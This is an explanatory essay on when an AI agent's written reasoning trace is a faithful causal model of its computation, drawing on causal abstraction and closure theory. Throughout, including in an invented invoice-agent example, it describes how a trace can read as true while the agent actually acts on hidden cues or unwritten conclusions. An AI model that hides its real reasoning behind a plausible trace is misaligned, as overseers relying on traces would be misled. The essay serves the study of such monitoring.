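# When a readable reasoning trace counts as a faithful higher-level model of an agent

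## The agent, its written trace and the question

A reasoning trace is the text that an AI agent writes between receiving a task and acting or answering. Most current agents run on large language models, programs trained to continue text, and their traces look a lot like a person working through a problem, including false starts and corrections. People read traces to learn why an agent did what it did, and they have few alternatives. The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic writes on its research site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that in the case of modern language models "nobody really knows how they work internally".

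Researchers also rely on traces. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 on chain-of-thought, the usual research name for such traces. They had a language model sort the papers by how much they relied on the trace. In 217 of them, a method or safety argument depended on the trace being a true account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers. These counts are only estimates, because the sorting was automatic and based on excerpts. But even at half that rate, many papers would depend on the assumption that the reasons in the text are the causes of the behaviour.

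### Tokens, calls and agents

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. In Anthropic's Claude models, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. It does this through a stack of layers, which produce long lists of numbers called activations. Ordinary users never see the activations, and researchers who do can only partly interpret them.

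A sampling step then picks one token, usually at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often this step picks a token other than the most likely one. The software adds the new token to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. A *call* here means the whole run from input text to output text, which can take thousands of these cycles. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, the company's models may produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one response.

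Customers often don't see the trace itself. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning tokens and offers a summary instead. Anthropic's guide *Thinking* explains that a different model writes the summary, that no setting returns the original, and that the newest Claude models hide even the summary unless the developer asks for it. The model that did the reasoning never receives the summary, so the summary cannot affect the answer, even if it describes the trace accurately. "Trace" below means the original tokens, which researchers can get from models with downloadable weights and companies can get from their own models.

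An agent usually consists of more than one call to a language model. A program decides which tokens each call receives, passes text from call to call, runs tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and may keep notes in a file. The calls, program, tools and notes together form a composite system. In the simplest arrangement, each call works on the previous call's output. Cloudflare's *Agentic patterns*, a catalogue of common designs, lists this as prompt chaining.

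### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew the distinction that most later work uses. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other, and it is dangerous when it is plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing explanation, and mistakes it for the model's actual grounds.

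Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, however carefully, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Their example is an imagined system that highlights words in the input as its supposed reasons, choosing random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although by construction the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decided.

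Jacovi and Goldberg also thought it a mistake to treat faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so there will always be some input on which the two differ. They proposed judging faithfulness by degree, and only for a given model, task or range of inputs. That advice is still sound, but it leaves open what to measure. Researchers don't observe the decision process directly, so they use proxies. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that different proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models.

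Barez and colleagues offer a firmer definition: an explanation is faithful when it describes a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation. This is, roughly, a simpler causal model that still correctly predicts what would happen if somebody changed one of its parts. On this view, a trace can leave out nearly all of the model's arithmetic and still be faithful, if it keeps the important causes and relates them correctly. They list four requirements: the steps must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the trace must omit no critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. Soundness fits awkwardly with the other three because, as Barez and colleagues concede, an accurate record of bad reasoning is still accurate.

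### The trace as state

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) starts from what the trace's tokens do in the model's computation, rather than how well they explain it. In its thought experiment, you are in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds your memory resets to what it was when you walked in. Before each reset you may read the board and add one word. You could still solve a long problem by writing down intermediate results. But you might do several sums in your head and write down only the last result, and you might use abbreviations that nobody else would understand. Someone who read the board as an account of your thinking could easily misunderstand how you solved the problem.

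The formal version is short. Let M be the model, treated as a fixed function from a token sequence to one further token, and let S(0) be the user's input. Each cycle applies M to everything written so far and appends the result:

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

where ⊕ means "followed by". Sampling makes M random, strictly speaking, and Levy and colleagues deal with this by counting the random seed as part of the call. One application of M can do only a limited amount of work, because the model has a fixed number of layers. Writing a result into the sequence lets the next application build on it, and this is how a model with limited capacity per cycle gets through a long problem. The sequence is therefore a *state* in the computer scientist's sense: it holds what the process needs in order to continue. A log of past work is a different thing, and many different computations could have left the same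 state behind.

Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems. The first is 1, and each later one comes from multiplying the earlier ones in pairs and adding up the products:

C(n) = C(0)·C(n−1) + C(1)·C(n−2) + … + C(n−1)·C(0)

Suppose M receives the numbers so far and appends the next. Asked for the sixth, it produces 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The process needed all of the first five numbers to reach 42, yet few people would call "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" an explanation of how it got there, because the multiplications and additions are missing. A different function might compute two numbers per cycle and write only the second. The trace would then be 1, 5, 42, with no sign that any numbers were skipped.

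In their second, more damaging variant, the function adds 10 to every number it writes, so the record becomes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. In each cycle it subtracts 10 from every entry, computes the next Catalan number, adds 10 and writes the result. At the end it subtracts 10 from the last entry and reports 42. This works as well as the original. The entries are also real causes, since changing the 12 to a 13 before the fourth cycle would make the next entry 17 instead of 15. But a reader who knew the Catalan formula and took the entries at face value would have predicted 407, because the function does not use "13" to mean thirteen.

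### Why stored activations add nothing

All of this assumes that only the tokens pass from one cycle to the next. But the software that runs language models also stores activations between cycles, in the key-value cache. If the cache held information that was not in the tokens, the whiteboard analogy would be wrong.

In a standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, the cache holds no information beyond the tokens so far. The activations at the bottom layer depend only on the token at each position. Each higher layer computes its activations at a position from the layer below, at that position and earlier ones, using weights that stay fixed while the model runs. Every activation is therefore a function of the tokens up to its own position, and the cache only avoids recomputing it. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that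 the cached quantities follow exactly from the model's other activations and so carry no further information. They also ran six models of up to 4 billion parameters with and without the cache, always taking the most likely token, and each model produced the same 30 tokens both ways.

Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, ran what looks like the same comparison and got the opposite result. On three open-weight models solving grade-school mathematics problems, the cached and uncached runs produced different token sequences every time. This happens because computers that store numbers in 16 bits round after each operation, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and cached and uncached runs add numbers in different orders. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, this difference determines which one the model picks. At 32-bit precision, the token differences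 disappeared. Two differences between the papers help reconcile their results. The proof by Qasim and colleagues assumes that the order of operations stays the same, and their test stopped at 30 tokens, while Chodavarapu and Xu let the models run to 128.

Because of the rounding, the tokens and weights alone do not quite determine the next token, which also depends on how the hardware did the arithmetic. Anthropic similarly warns its customers that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at temperature zero. It seems fair to treat the hardware's arithmetic as part of the function M, as Levy and colleagues treat the random seed. Repeating the same operations on the same tokens reproduces the same cache. The argument depends on the architecture, though, and does not apply to designs that pass hidden vectors from one cycle to the next.

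A standard transformer's answer could depend throughout on a conclusion that never appears in its text. The model could reach the conclusion in its activations, leave it out of the text, and reach it again in every later cycle because the same tokens lead there each time. Recomputing those activations takes the model's weights as well as the tokens, so a person reading only the text could not do it.

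### Same symbols, two readings

Levy and colleagues distinguish the *tokens*, which are the symbols as the model processes them, from the *text*, which is what a person takes the same symbols to mean. The tokens can fully determine what comes next even when the text does not.

A similar gap appears in real traces. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had a model continue many times from successive points in its own trace and counted how often it reached its original final answer. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model checked its work twice, first for an error in the problem setup and later for one in the coordinates of point A. The first check did not change the chance of reaching the original answer. The second, which uncovered a wrong sign, raised it from about 52% to about 94%. The second remark looks more specific in hindsight, but language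 models asked to pick out the important steps from the text alone did only moderately well.

How far the gap extends has to be tested by experiment, separately for each agent. The version with 10 added proves that a process can run on symbols whose face value misleads the reader, but not that language models do this. Levy and colleagues' argument therefore does not support their flat statement that reasoning tokens are not a faithful explanation. They also give a reason to expect the opposite in many cases. For a model that learned from human writing, using words in roughly their human sense may be easiest, and a private code would take extra work.

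### An invoice agent

In an invented example, a company has an agent that handles invoices in two calls. Call 1 reads an invoice, checks the supplier against a list of known suppliers, and writes a note with the amount and whether the supplier is known. Call 2 reads only the note and a standing instruction to pay if the supplier is known and the amount is no more than 500, and otherwise to hold the invoice for a person to look at. For one invoice, the note reads "Amount: 420. Supplier: known." and the agent pays.

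A clerk who reads the note will believe that the agent paid because the amount was under the limit and the supplier was on the list, and that it would have held the invoice if the amount had been 620 or the supplier had not been on the list. The clerk may well be right.

Suppose the company had a second agent, built the same way except that call 1 also responds to the invoice's layout. It writes "420" when the layout is ordinary and "420.00" when the layout is odd. Call 2 pays on the first form and holds on the second, whatever the amount or supplier. If the invoices with an odd layout happen to be exactly those that are too large or come from strangers, the two agents will make the same decisions, and every note will be true. Apart from sampling, the note's tokens determine what call 2 does in both agents, but the two facts that the clerk takes from the note determine it only in the first.

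The clerk has a stack of notes and a record of payments, but neither shows which agent the company owns. When is the story in the note a correct causal model of this agent?

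## Turn the trace into a causal model and fix the standard it must meet

The clerk's story is simple enough to write as a causal model, and an exact condition defines when one causal model correctly simplifies another. Testing the story against that condition is conclusive only if the tester makes some choices in advance, most importantly how to read the note.

### Variables, arrows and functions

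In a structural causal model, each variable either gets its value from outside the model or has a function that computes it from other variables. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, call a setting of all the outside variables a *context*. An arrow runs from X to Y if changing X alone changes the output of Y's function in some context and under some setting of the other variables. An intervention, written X ← x, replaces X's function with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged.

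For the invoice agent, the context is the invoice that arrives. The clerk's model has three variables, each with a function: the amount in the note (A), the supplier's status in the note (K) and the decision (D).

A = the amount on the invoice

K = known if the supplier is on the list, otherwise unknown

D = pay if K = known and A ≤ 500, otherwise hold

Arrows run from A to D and from K to D. The note supplies only the values of A and K. The function for D comes from the standing instruction, which the clerk assumes call 2 follows. Longer traces also leave out the function. For example, "The amount is 420, which is fine, so I can pay" gives a value and a conclusion but not the general rule that connects them. A limit of 450 would fit that sentence as well as a limit of 500. Anyone who wants to test the trace must therefore write the rule out.

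The arrows that the clerk leaves out also matter. Call 1 writes the note from left to right, so the amount is already in its input when it writes the word after "Supplier:", and could influence that word. The clerk's model has no arrow from A to K, so it predicts that call 1 would still write "known" if somebody changed the amount to 620 halfway through the note. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2024) describes a standard rule for grouping detailed variables into clusters, in which one cluster has an arrow to another if any variable in the first directly affects any variable in the second. By that rule, even a slight effect of the amount's tokens on the supplier's tokens puts an arrow from A to K.

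### The maps τ and ω

The low-level model of the same agent contains every token of the invoice, the note and the output, and every activation in both calls. The abstraction map τ takes a complete state of this model and returns values for A, K and D. For the clerk, τ ignores the activations and reads A from the number after "Amount:", K from the word after "Supplier:" and D from the decision that call 2 outputs. It maps both "420" and "420.00" to A = 420.

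A second map, ω, translates low-level interventions into high-level ones. For example, it translates overwriting the note with "Amount: 620. Supplier: known." into setting A ← 620 and K ← known. Beckers and Halpern derive ω from τ, so the analyst cannot choose it freely. They take all the low-level states compatible with the low-level intervention and translate each with τ. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states in which certain variables have certain values, ω assigns the intervention that sets those variables to those values. Otherwise, ω is undefined for that intervention. It is defined for overwriting the whole note, but not for fixing only the first digit of the amount as 6, because the amount could still be 6, 62 or 620.

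Write M_L(u, i) for the state that the low-level model reaches in context u under intervention i, M_H for the same thing in the high-level model, and τ_U for the map that translates contexts. The high-level model is correct if

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

for every context u and every allowed intervention i. The left side means: edit the agent's note, let the agent run, and read off what happened. The right side means: read the edit, make the same change in the simple model, and compute what should happen. When the two always agree, mathematicians say that the diagram of maps *commutes*.

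The clerk's two possible agents are the *plain agent*, which follows the standing instruction, and the *layout agent*, which holds an invoice only if the amount has decimals. Suppose an ordinary invoice for 420 arrives from a known supplier, and somebody overwrites the note before call 2 reads it.

| Note that call 2 receives | Clerk's model | Plain agent | Layout agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount: 420. Supplier: known. | pay | pay | pay |
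| Amount: 620. Supplier: known. | hold | hold | pay |
| Amount: 420. Supplier: unknown. | hold | hold | pay |
| Amount: 420.00. Supplier: known. | pay | pay | hold |

The top row shows the note that call 1 would have written anyway. The clerk has seen only cases like that. The condition fails for the layout agent in each of the other rows.

### From exact transformation to constructive abstraction

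Several definitions of abstraction use this condition, and they differ in how much they let the analyst choose. The loosest is the *exact transformation*, which *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein et al., 2017) introduced for probabilistic models. It requires the two routes to lead to the same probability distribution over high-level states for every allowed intervention. The analyst chooses the distribution over contexts, the list of allowed interventions and, within limits, ω.

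Beckers and Halpern show that this is far too permissive. Any two models, however unrelated, are exact transformations of each other if each has a single context with probability 1, the only intervention allowed is doing nothing, and τ maps every state of one model to the state the other actually ends up in. Under these conditions, the two routes agree. Similarly, if a clerk has one paid invoice and cannot edit notes, any story that ends in "pay" will fit.

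Requiring the condition to hold for every distribution over contexts removes this example, but Beckers and Halpern give others. In one, two models have the same two yes-or-no variables. The second variable copies the first in one model and is independent of it in the other. Suppose the only allowed intervention in the copying model is to set the first variable, and the only allowed intervention in the independent model is to set both variables to the same value. If ω matches these interventions, both models pass, even though only one has an arrow between the variables. The equivalent mistake with an agent would be to rewrite the note, change the decision to match, and count both changes as an edit of the note. Deriving ω from τ prevents this.

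An analyst could also add a high-level variable with a value that no low-level state maps to. For example, they could give the clerk's model a "suspicion" variable that τ always sets to "off", then invent any consequences for "on". To prevent this, Beckers and Halpern require τ to be *surjective*, meaning that every high-level state must correspond to at least one low-level state. A high-level model that meets the condition with a surjective τ and the derived ω is a *τ-abstraction*.

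In a *strong* τ-abstraction, every possible high-level intervention must also have a low-level counterpart, and the condition must hold for every low-level intervention to which ω applies. Some sensible models fail this test. Beckers and Halpern describe an object by its velocity, height and mass at the low level, and by its kinetic and potential energy at the high level. Changing only the mass changes both energies, but ω maps that change to no intervention at all, because every combination of energies is still possible with a suitable velocity and height. The high-level model is a τ-abstraction if the only allowed intervention sets all three quantities at once, but it is not a strong one. A trace model can fail for a different reason. If the reader takes both "the amount" and "whether it is over the limit" from the same number in the note, no low-level intervention can set the two separately.

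Beckers and Halpern expect *constructive* abstraction to be the most useful definition in practice. It is a strong τ-abstraction in which the low-level variables fall into separate clusters, one for each high-level variable, and each cluster has its own reading rule. A leftover cluster contains everything that τ ignores. In their example, 99 voters are split into three groups of 33, and the high-level model keeps only each group's total. The clerk's way of reading has this form because some tokens give A, others give K, the output gives D, and the activations fall in the leftover cluster.

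Under Beckers and Halpern's definition, setting a variable in the leftover cluster, which the high-level model ignores, counts as doing nothing at the high level, so it must not change any high-level variable. A trace could hardly ever meet that requirement, because the ignored variables include the activations in call 2 that produce the decision, and overwriting them can change it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines ω only for interventions that set whole clusters and leave the ignored variables alone. This seems the right version for a trace, since a clerk who says that the agent paid because the amount was small makes no prediction about what would happen if an engineer scrambled the agent's activations.

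Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, note that there is no consensus on which of these definitions to use, and they add a stricter one, in which each function in the high-level model must match its own arrangement of low-level parts. For the invoice agent, the payment rule would have to match call 2, and the rule for K would have to match whatever in call 1 checks the list. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often real abstractions meet this stricter definition. The form of constructive abstraction that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use is strict enough to distinguish the plain agent from the layout agent, and it requires only edits to text.

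### Total cholesterol

Even a careful reader can choose a variable that doesn't work as a cause. Rubenstein and colleagues give the example of total blood cholesterol, which researchers once thought was an important factor in heart disease. When researchers assigned patients to diets that would raise or lower it, some experiments found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease and others found the opposite.

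Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol. Rubenstein and colleagues cite a scientific consensus that LDL is harmful and HDL is protective. One diet might bring a patient to, say, 160 LDL and 60 HDL, and another to 120 LDL and 100 HDL. Both diets set the total to 220, so ω maps them to the same high-level intervention, but a patient on the first diet is at greater risk of heart disease. No function of total cholesterol can predict that risk correctly for both diets, because the risk depends on how the doctor raised the total.

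Total cholesterol and heart disease are correlated, so any causal model of just these two variables that fits the data must have an arrow between them. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025), Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald argue that, under one interpretation of the interventions, the model makes wrong predictions whichever way the arrow points. A correlation between an agent's notes and its payments can mislead in the same way, because a model of just those two variables needs an arrow to fit the data, even if neither direction is correct.

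In the layout agent, A behaves like total cholesterol. A tester can set A to 420 by writing "420" or "420.00", and the agent pays in one case and holds in the other. One remedy is to split A into separate variables for the amount and its format, just as total cholesterol was split into LDL and HDL. The resulting model of the layout agent is correct, but it no longer matches the clerk's story, because the amount now has no effect on the decision.

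Another remedy, from *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019), is to weight each low-level intervention by how likely it is to be the one somebody used to carry out the high-level one. In the paper's example, somebody could in principle set a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but real heaters have fans and usually spread the heat fairly evenly. The weighting makes sense for heaters, but for the layout agent it could hide the problem in the bottom row of the table. If 99 notes in 100 have whole numbers written without decimals, the model's prediction for A ← 420 and K ← known will be right 99% of the time.

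### Average and worst-case error

Few useful models meet the commuting condition exactly. Beckers and colleagues maintain that high-level models in science are generally only approximate. Their main example is a model of El Niño that reduces detailed maps of Pacific wind and sea temperature to one variable each. Its predictions are close to what happens but not exact.

To measure how closely a high-level model approximates a low-level one, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues combine a distance between high-level states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the mean or the maximum. In one of their examples, the low-level model adds two whole numbers and the high-level model works only in multiples of ten. Given 17 and 25, the low-level model gets 42, which rounds down to 40. The high-level model rounds each number down first and gets 10 + 20 = 30. If all final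 digits are equally likely, this error of 10 occurs in 45% of cases and the error is otherwise zero, so the mean error is 4.5 and the maximum is 10.

For an agent that either pays or holds, the simplest distance is 0 if the model predicted the decision correctly and 1 if it didn't. Suppose a tester makes three edits to the note, each on 100 different invoices, and counts how often the agent's decision differs from the clerk's prediction:

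| Edit to the note | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|
| Raise the amount above the limit | 0.08 |
| Change "known" to "unknown" | 0.02 |
| Add ".00" to the amount | 0.35 |

The mean is (0.08 + 0.02 + 0.35) / 3 = 0.15, and the maximum is 0.35. If the company had decided to accept a disagreement rate of up to 0.20, the note would pass on the mean and fail on the maximum.

The mean depends heavily on which edits are on the list. Ten more edits with a rate of 0.02 each would bring it down to 0.05, while the maximum would stay at 0.35. Weighting the edits by how common they are also lowers the mean. If only 1% of real changes to notes add decimals and the other two kinds are equally common, the weighted mean is about 0.05. This is a reasonable forecast of how often the clerk will be wrong on an ordinary day, but a poor guide if someone can choose the case, such as a supplier who has learned that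 the format of the number matters and can exploit this on every invoice.

The maximum covers only the edits that somebody thought of, so the true worst case could be higher. The figure of 0.35 is also an average over 100 invoices. Beckers and colleagues treat models with probabilities the same way, averaging over contexts and taking the maximum over interventions. In their version without probabilities, they take the maximum over contexts too, so a single wrong prediction would give an error of 1.

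The distance should also depend on the purpose. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of distance open for this reason, and let researchers give no weight to variables they don't care about. The company might count an unexpected payment as much worse than an unexpected hold, because a hold only causes a delay. It usually seems best to report the rate for each edit, and to use the maximum when a wrong prediction could do serious harm.

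### The triviality objection

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a naive account of computation, nearly any physical system carries out nearly any computation, given a convenient enough translation of the system's states into the computation's states. Causal abstraction also requires the translation to survive interventions, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that this requirement alone is not enough to solve the problem.

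Their argument concerns attempts to find an algorithm inside a neural network. Researchers apply a reversible map to each layer's activations and look for the algorithm's variables in the result. To test a match, they run the network on one input, replace the part thought to hold a variable with the same part from a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call this replacement an *interchange intervention*.

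Sutter and colleagues show that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The theorem needs a few more assumptions, which they consider reasonable. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must preserve all the information about the input and must have activations that lead to each possible output. The network must also be large enough to hold the algorithm's variables. Roughly speaking, a sufficiently powerful map can carry out the algorithm itself, whatever the network was doing. It can work out the input from the activations, calculate what the algorithm would do, and choose new activations that produce that output.

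They also tested this in practice. One task was to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The hypothetical algorithm had one inner variable, the order in which the names appeared. With a complex non-linear map, this algorithm predicted the effects of interventions with 100% accuracy even in language models with random weights, which could not do the task. With only linear maps allowed, its accuracy was close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and during training it roughly followed the model's ability to do the task.

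Another result suggests a possible solution. The map's accuracy was low on test sentences with names that were not in the sentences used to fit it. It had learned something about particular names rather than a general variable for their order. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative about a network without some assumption about how the network encodes information.

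### Why the map needs limits

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but are less worried by it. They are inclined to say that a network carries out the algorithm even if the map is complicated, because an experimenter can use the map to control the network in terms of the algorithm. If the goal is only to explain one precisely defined behaviour, they find it hard to see what more an explanation could provide.

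But people usually want to know what a system will do in cases they haven't seen, and here Geiger, Harding and Icard agree that the map needs limits. They imagine a child who sees two pairs of pictures, each pair either "same" or "different", and can tell whether both pairs show the same relation. If the child does this by comparing the two relations, the same method should work when the pictures change from faces to arrows. An explanation based on a map that fits only the pictures already tested gives no reason to expect this. They also cite experiments by Huang and colleagues, who used only linear maps and found variables that helped predict how well a model would do on variants of a task, such as a price question with the price in Turkish lira.

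Limits of this kind are already common in practice. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama does arithmetic, searches for a variable only in small linear subspaces of the activations. This limit assumes that the model stores the variable linearly, and nobody has shown that language models store everything that way. Sutter and colleagues advise making the assumption only where there is some reason to believe it. Otherwise researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do that.

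People read traces mostly to predict what an agent will do next time, so the argument for limits applies to them with full force.

### How far ordinary reading protects a trace

A trace has an advantage over activations because it comes with a map, τ, that nobody designed to fit the agent. English speakers agreed on what "420" and "known" mean before the company bought its software. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues depends on choosing the map to suit the network and the algorithm. If τ is ordinary reading, we can't choose it that way, so the commuting condition becomes a factual claim that can be false, and it is false for the layout agent.

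The protection disappears if the tester adjusts the reading afterwards. An engineer could defend the layout agent by proposing that "420.00" in a note means "do not pay this". With that reading, a one-line model predicts every decision in the table. The model describes the layout agent correctly, but it differs from the clerk's reading of the note, which is what was being tested.

A trace that doesn't match its ordinary reading may therefore still be meaningful. The function that added 10 to every Catalan number also failed on a literal reading, but anyone who subtracts 10 can recover the correct values. A private code like this differs from an arbitrary lookup table because it works on new cases. A tester who suspects a code can work it out from some of the notes and then apply it, unchanged, to notes from other invoices, much as Sutter and colleagues tried their map on new names. Whether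 readers and agents normally use words in the same sense is a separate question that needs its own experiments.

Real traces are also vaguer than the invoice note. If the note from call 1 were "supplier looks fine", a reader could take it as K = known or as a remark about the quality of the paperwork. If the tester chooses between these readings after seeing whether the agent paid, the map is no longer fixed. The simplest safeguard is to have people code the notes without seeing the decisions, or to write a coding rule before the first test. The tester should also fix the functions in advance, since moving the limit from 500 to 450 after seeing the results could explain away some of the failures.

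Ordinary reading does not protect against a model that is correct but too small. Many traces end with a line that states the answer, such as "Decision: pay", and the agent then gives that answer. A model with a single arrow from the stated decision to the actual one will pass almost every test, but it leaves out every reason for the decision. To test the clerk's story, the model has to include the amount and the supplier.

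## Check whether the trace carries everything its own future depends on

Testing the clerk's story against the commuting condition requires a written payment rule, but the clerk can check a more basic property first. A level of description has *closure* if its future depends on the present details only through the level's own variables. If the decision depends on something that the note's meaning leaves out, such as the format of the number, then no rule about the amount and the supplier can be exactly right.

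Ordinary software has this property. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the new value of c depends only on the values of a and b, whatever individual electrons in the transistors are doing. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ask when a coarse description of a system is self-contained in the same way. They define informational, causal and computational closure, and prove how the three are related.

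### Two ways to predict the same meanings

Let X be a detailed process that unfolds step by step, and let Z be a coarse version of it, given by Z(t) = f(X(t)) for a fixed reading rule f. For a trace, X(t) is the whole token sequence after t steps, and Z(t) is what that sequence means to a reader. The rule f is the part of the abstraction map τ that maps the text to its meaning.

Two pasts of a process belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the process's *ε-machine* (epsilon-machine). The ε-machine keeps only the differences in the past that matter for prediction. In the plain agent, a note for 420 and a note for 430 from known suppliers lead to the same decision, so they share a causal state, while a note for 620 belongs to a different one.

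The ε-machine of Z predicts meanings from past meanings. Rosas and colleagues add a *υ-machine* (upsilon-machine), which also predicts the future of Z but uses the detailed past of X:

- ε-machine: two pasts of Z share a state if P(future of Z | past of Z) is the same for both.
- υ-machine: two pasts of X share a state if P(future of Z | past of X) is the same for both.

Suppose the company tries a third agent, whose call 2 is sensitive to wording. It holds the invoice with probability 0.1 if the note reads "Amount: 420. Supplier: known." and with probability 0.5 if the note reads "Supplier known, amount 420." The two notes mean the same thing, and call 1 writes each of them half the time. The ε-machine has a single state for both notes, with a 0.3 probability of a hold. The υ-machine has two states, because someone who sees the tokens can forecast better.

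### Informational and causal closure

Z is *informationally closed* if the detailed past adds nothing to the prediction of Z:

I(past of X ; future of Z | past of Z) = 0

Here I is conditional mutual information. It measures, in bits, how much the detailed past reduces uncertainty about the future once the coarse past is known. It must be zero for futures of every length.

Z is *causally closed*, in the sense of Rosas and colleagues, if the states of its ε-machine and its υ-machine match one to one. Their Theorem 1 proves that this is equivalent to the earlier condition, even though it compares the structure of two machines and not just an amount of information. The υ-machine makes only the distinctions needed for the best possible forecast of Z. If past meanings allow that forecast, the states of the ε-machine must include all of those distinctions. They can't include any others, because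 the ε-machine also makes as few distinctions as possible.

The term "causal closure" implies more than its definition establishes. The review *Emergence* (2025) explains it as the ability to control a system at the coarse level without any lower-level knowledge. But the definition contains only probabilities of what follows what, and whether these support control depends on further conditions.

### Tokens and meanings

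Levy and colleagues emphasise that only the tokens carry information from one cycle to the next, so a standard transformer is closed at the token level apart from sampling noise. This closure requires the full sequence. The latest sentence is usually not enough, because the model can also use earlier text, such as an invoice thousands of tokens back.

This is little comfort to a reader, because the tokens are just as closed in the layout agent and in the function that adds 10 to every Catalan number. What the clerk needs is closure at the level of meanings, and the architecture doesn't guarantee that. The rule f treats many strings as one meaning, which is safe only if all of those strings lead to the same probabilities for later meanings. Rosas and colleagues show this with a chain of three states, a, b and c, in which the coarse description merges a and b. It is closed exactly when

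p(c | a) = p(c | b)

If a and b are the two wordings of the note and c is a hold, the third agent fails because 0.1 does not equal 0.5.

Two texts with the same summary can also call for different updates when new evidence arrives. Dixon (2026), in *Foundations of Stochastic Lexical Calculus*, imagines two market reports that a reader would sum up with the same probabilities: 0.6 that investors are in a mood to take risks, 0.3 that the picture is mixed, and 0.1 that they are avoiding risk. One report is optimistic because inflation is falling, and the other because company earnings are improving. If the sentence "inflation unexpectedly rises" is then added to both, the reader's probabilities may change much more for the first report than for the second, so the original three probabilities are not enough to work out the new ones.

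Dixon also tested whether a language model's probabilities could serve as a state that one updates step by step. The raw probabilities failed a test, fixed in advance, of whether they stayed stable when the prompt changed but the information didn't. After separate calibration for each prompt, a three-state summary passed. Its forecasts covered 28 of 30 new eight-step paths (93%), against a target of 90%. Thirty paths is a small sample, and probabilities over a few fixed categories are much simpler than a reasoning trace. Still, the first result is a good reason not to assume closure just because two texts carry the same information.

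### The size of the leak in the two-wordings example

The same quantity that defines informational closure also measures how far a level falls short of it. For a decision with two outcomes, one of which has probability p, the uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when it is a fair coin toss.

The hold probability is 0.1 or 0.5, depending on the wording of the third agent's note. A reader who knows only the note's meaning has to average over the two wordings, which gives ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.3.

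| What the reader knows | Probability of a hold | Uncertainty in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning only | 0.3 | 0.8813 |
| The meaning and the first wording | 0.1 | 0.4690 |
| The meaning and the second wording | 0.5 | 1.0000 |

The first value comes from 0.3 × 1.737 + 0.7 × 0.515, and the second from 0.1 × 3.322 + 0.9 × 0.152. Since the two wordings are equally likely, a reader who knows the wording has an average uncertainty of ½ × (0.4690 + 1.0000) = 0.7345 bits. The leak is the difference:

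H(0.3) − ½[H(0.1) + H(0.5)] = 0.8813 − 0.7345 ≈ 0.147 bits

So the wording accounts for about a sixth of the uncertainty left once the reader knows the meaning. If the first wording always led to a payment and the second always led to a hold, the leak would be a full bit.

A leak of zero would mean that both wordings give the same probability of a hold. The agent could still be unpredictable. If the probability were 0.3 under both wordings, the reader would have 0.8813 bits of uncertainty, and knowing the wording would not reduce it. The clerk could also have the wrong rule, because closure concerns the choice of variables, and a clerk who thinks the limit is 450 uses the same variables as one who thinks it is 500.

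Like the mean error, the leak depends on how often each case occurs. If call 1 used the second wording in only 1 note out of 100, the leak would fall to about 0.007 bits, although that wording would still raise the probability of a hold from 0.1 to 0.5. So it is better to report the two probabilities alongside the leak.

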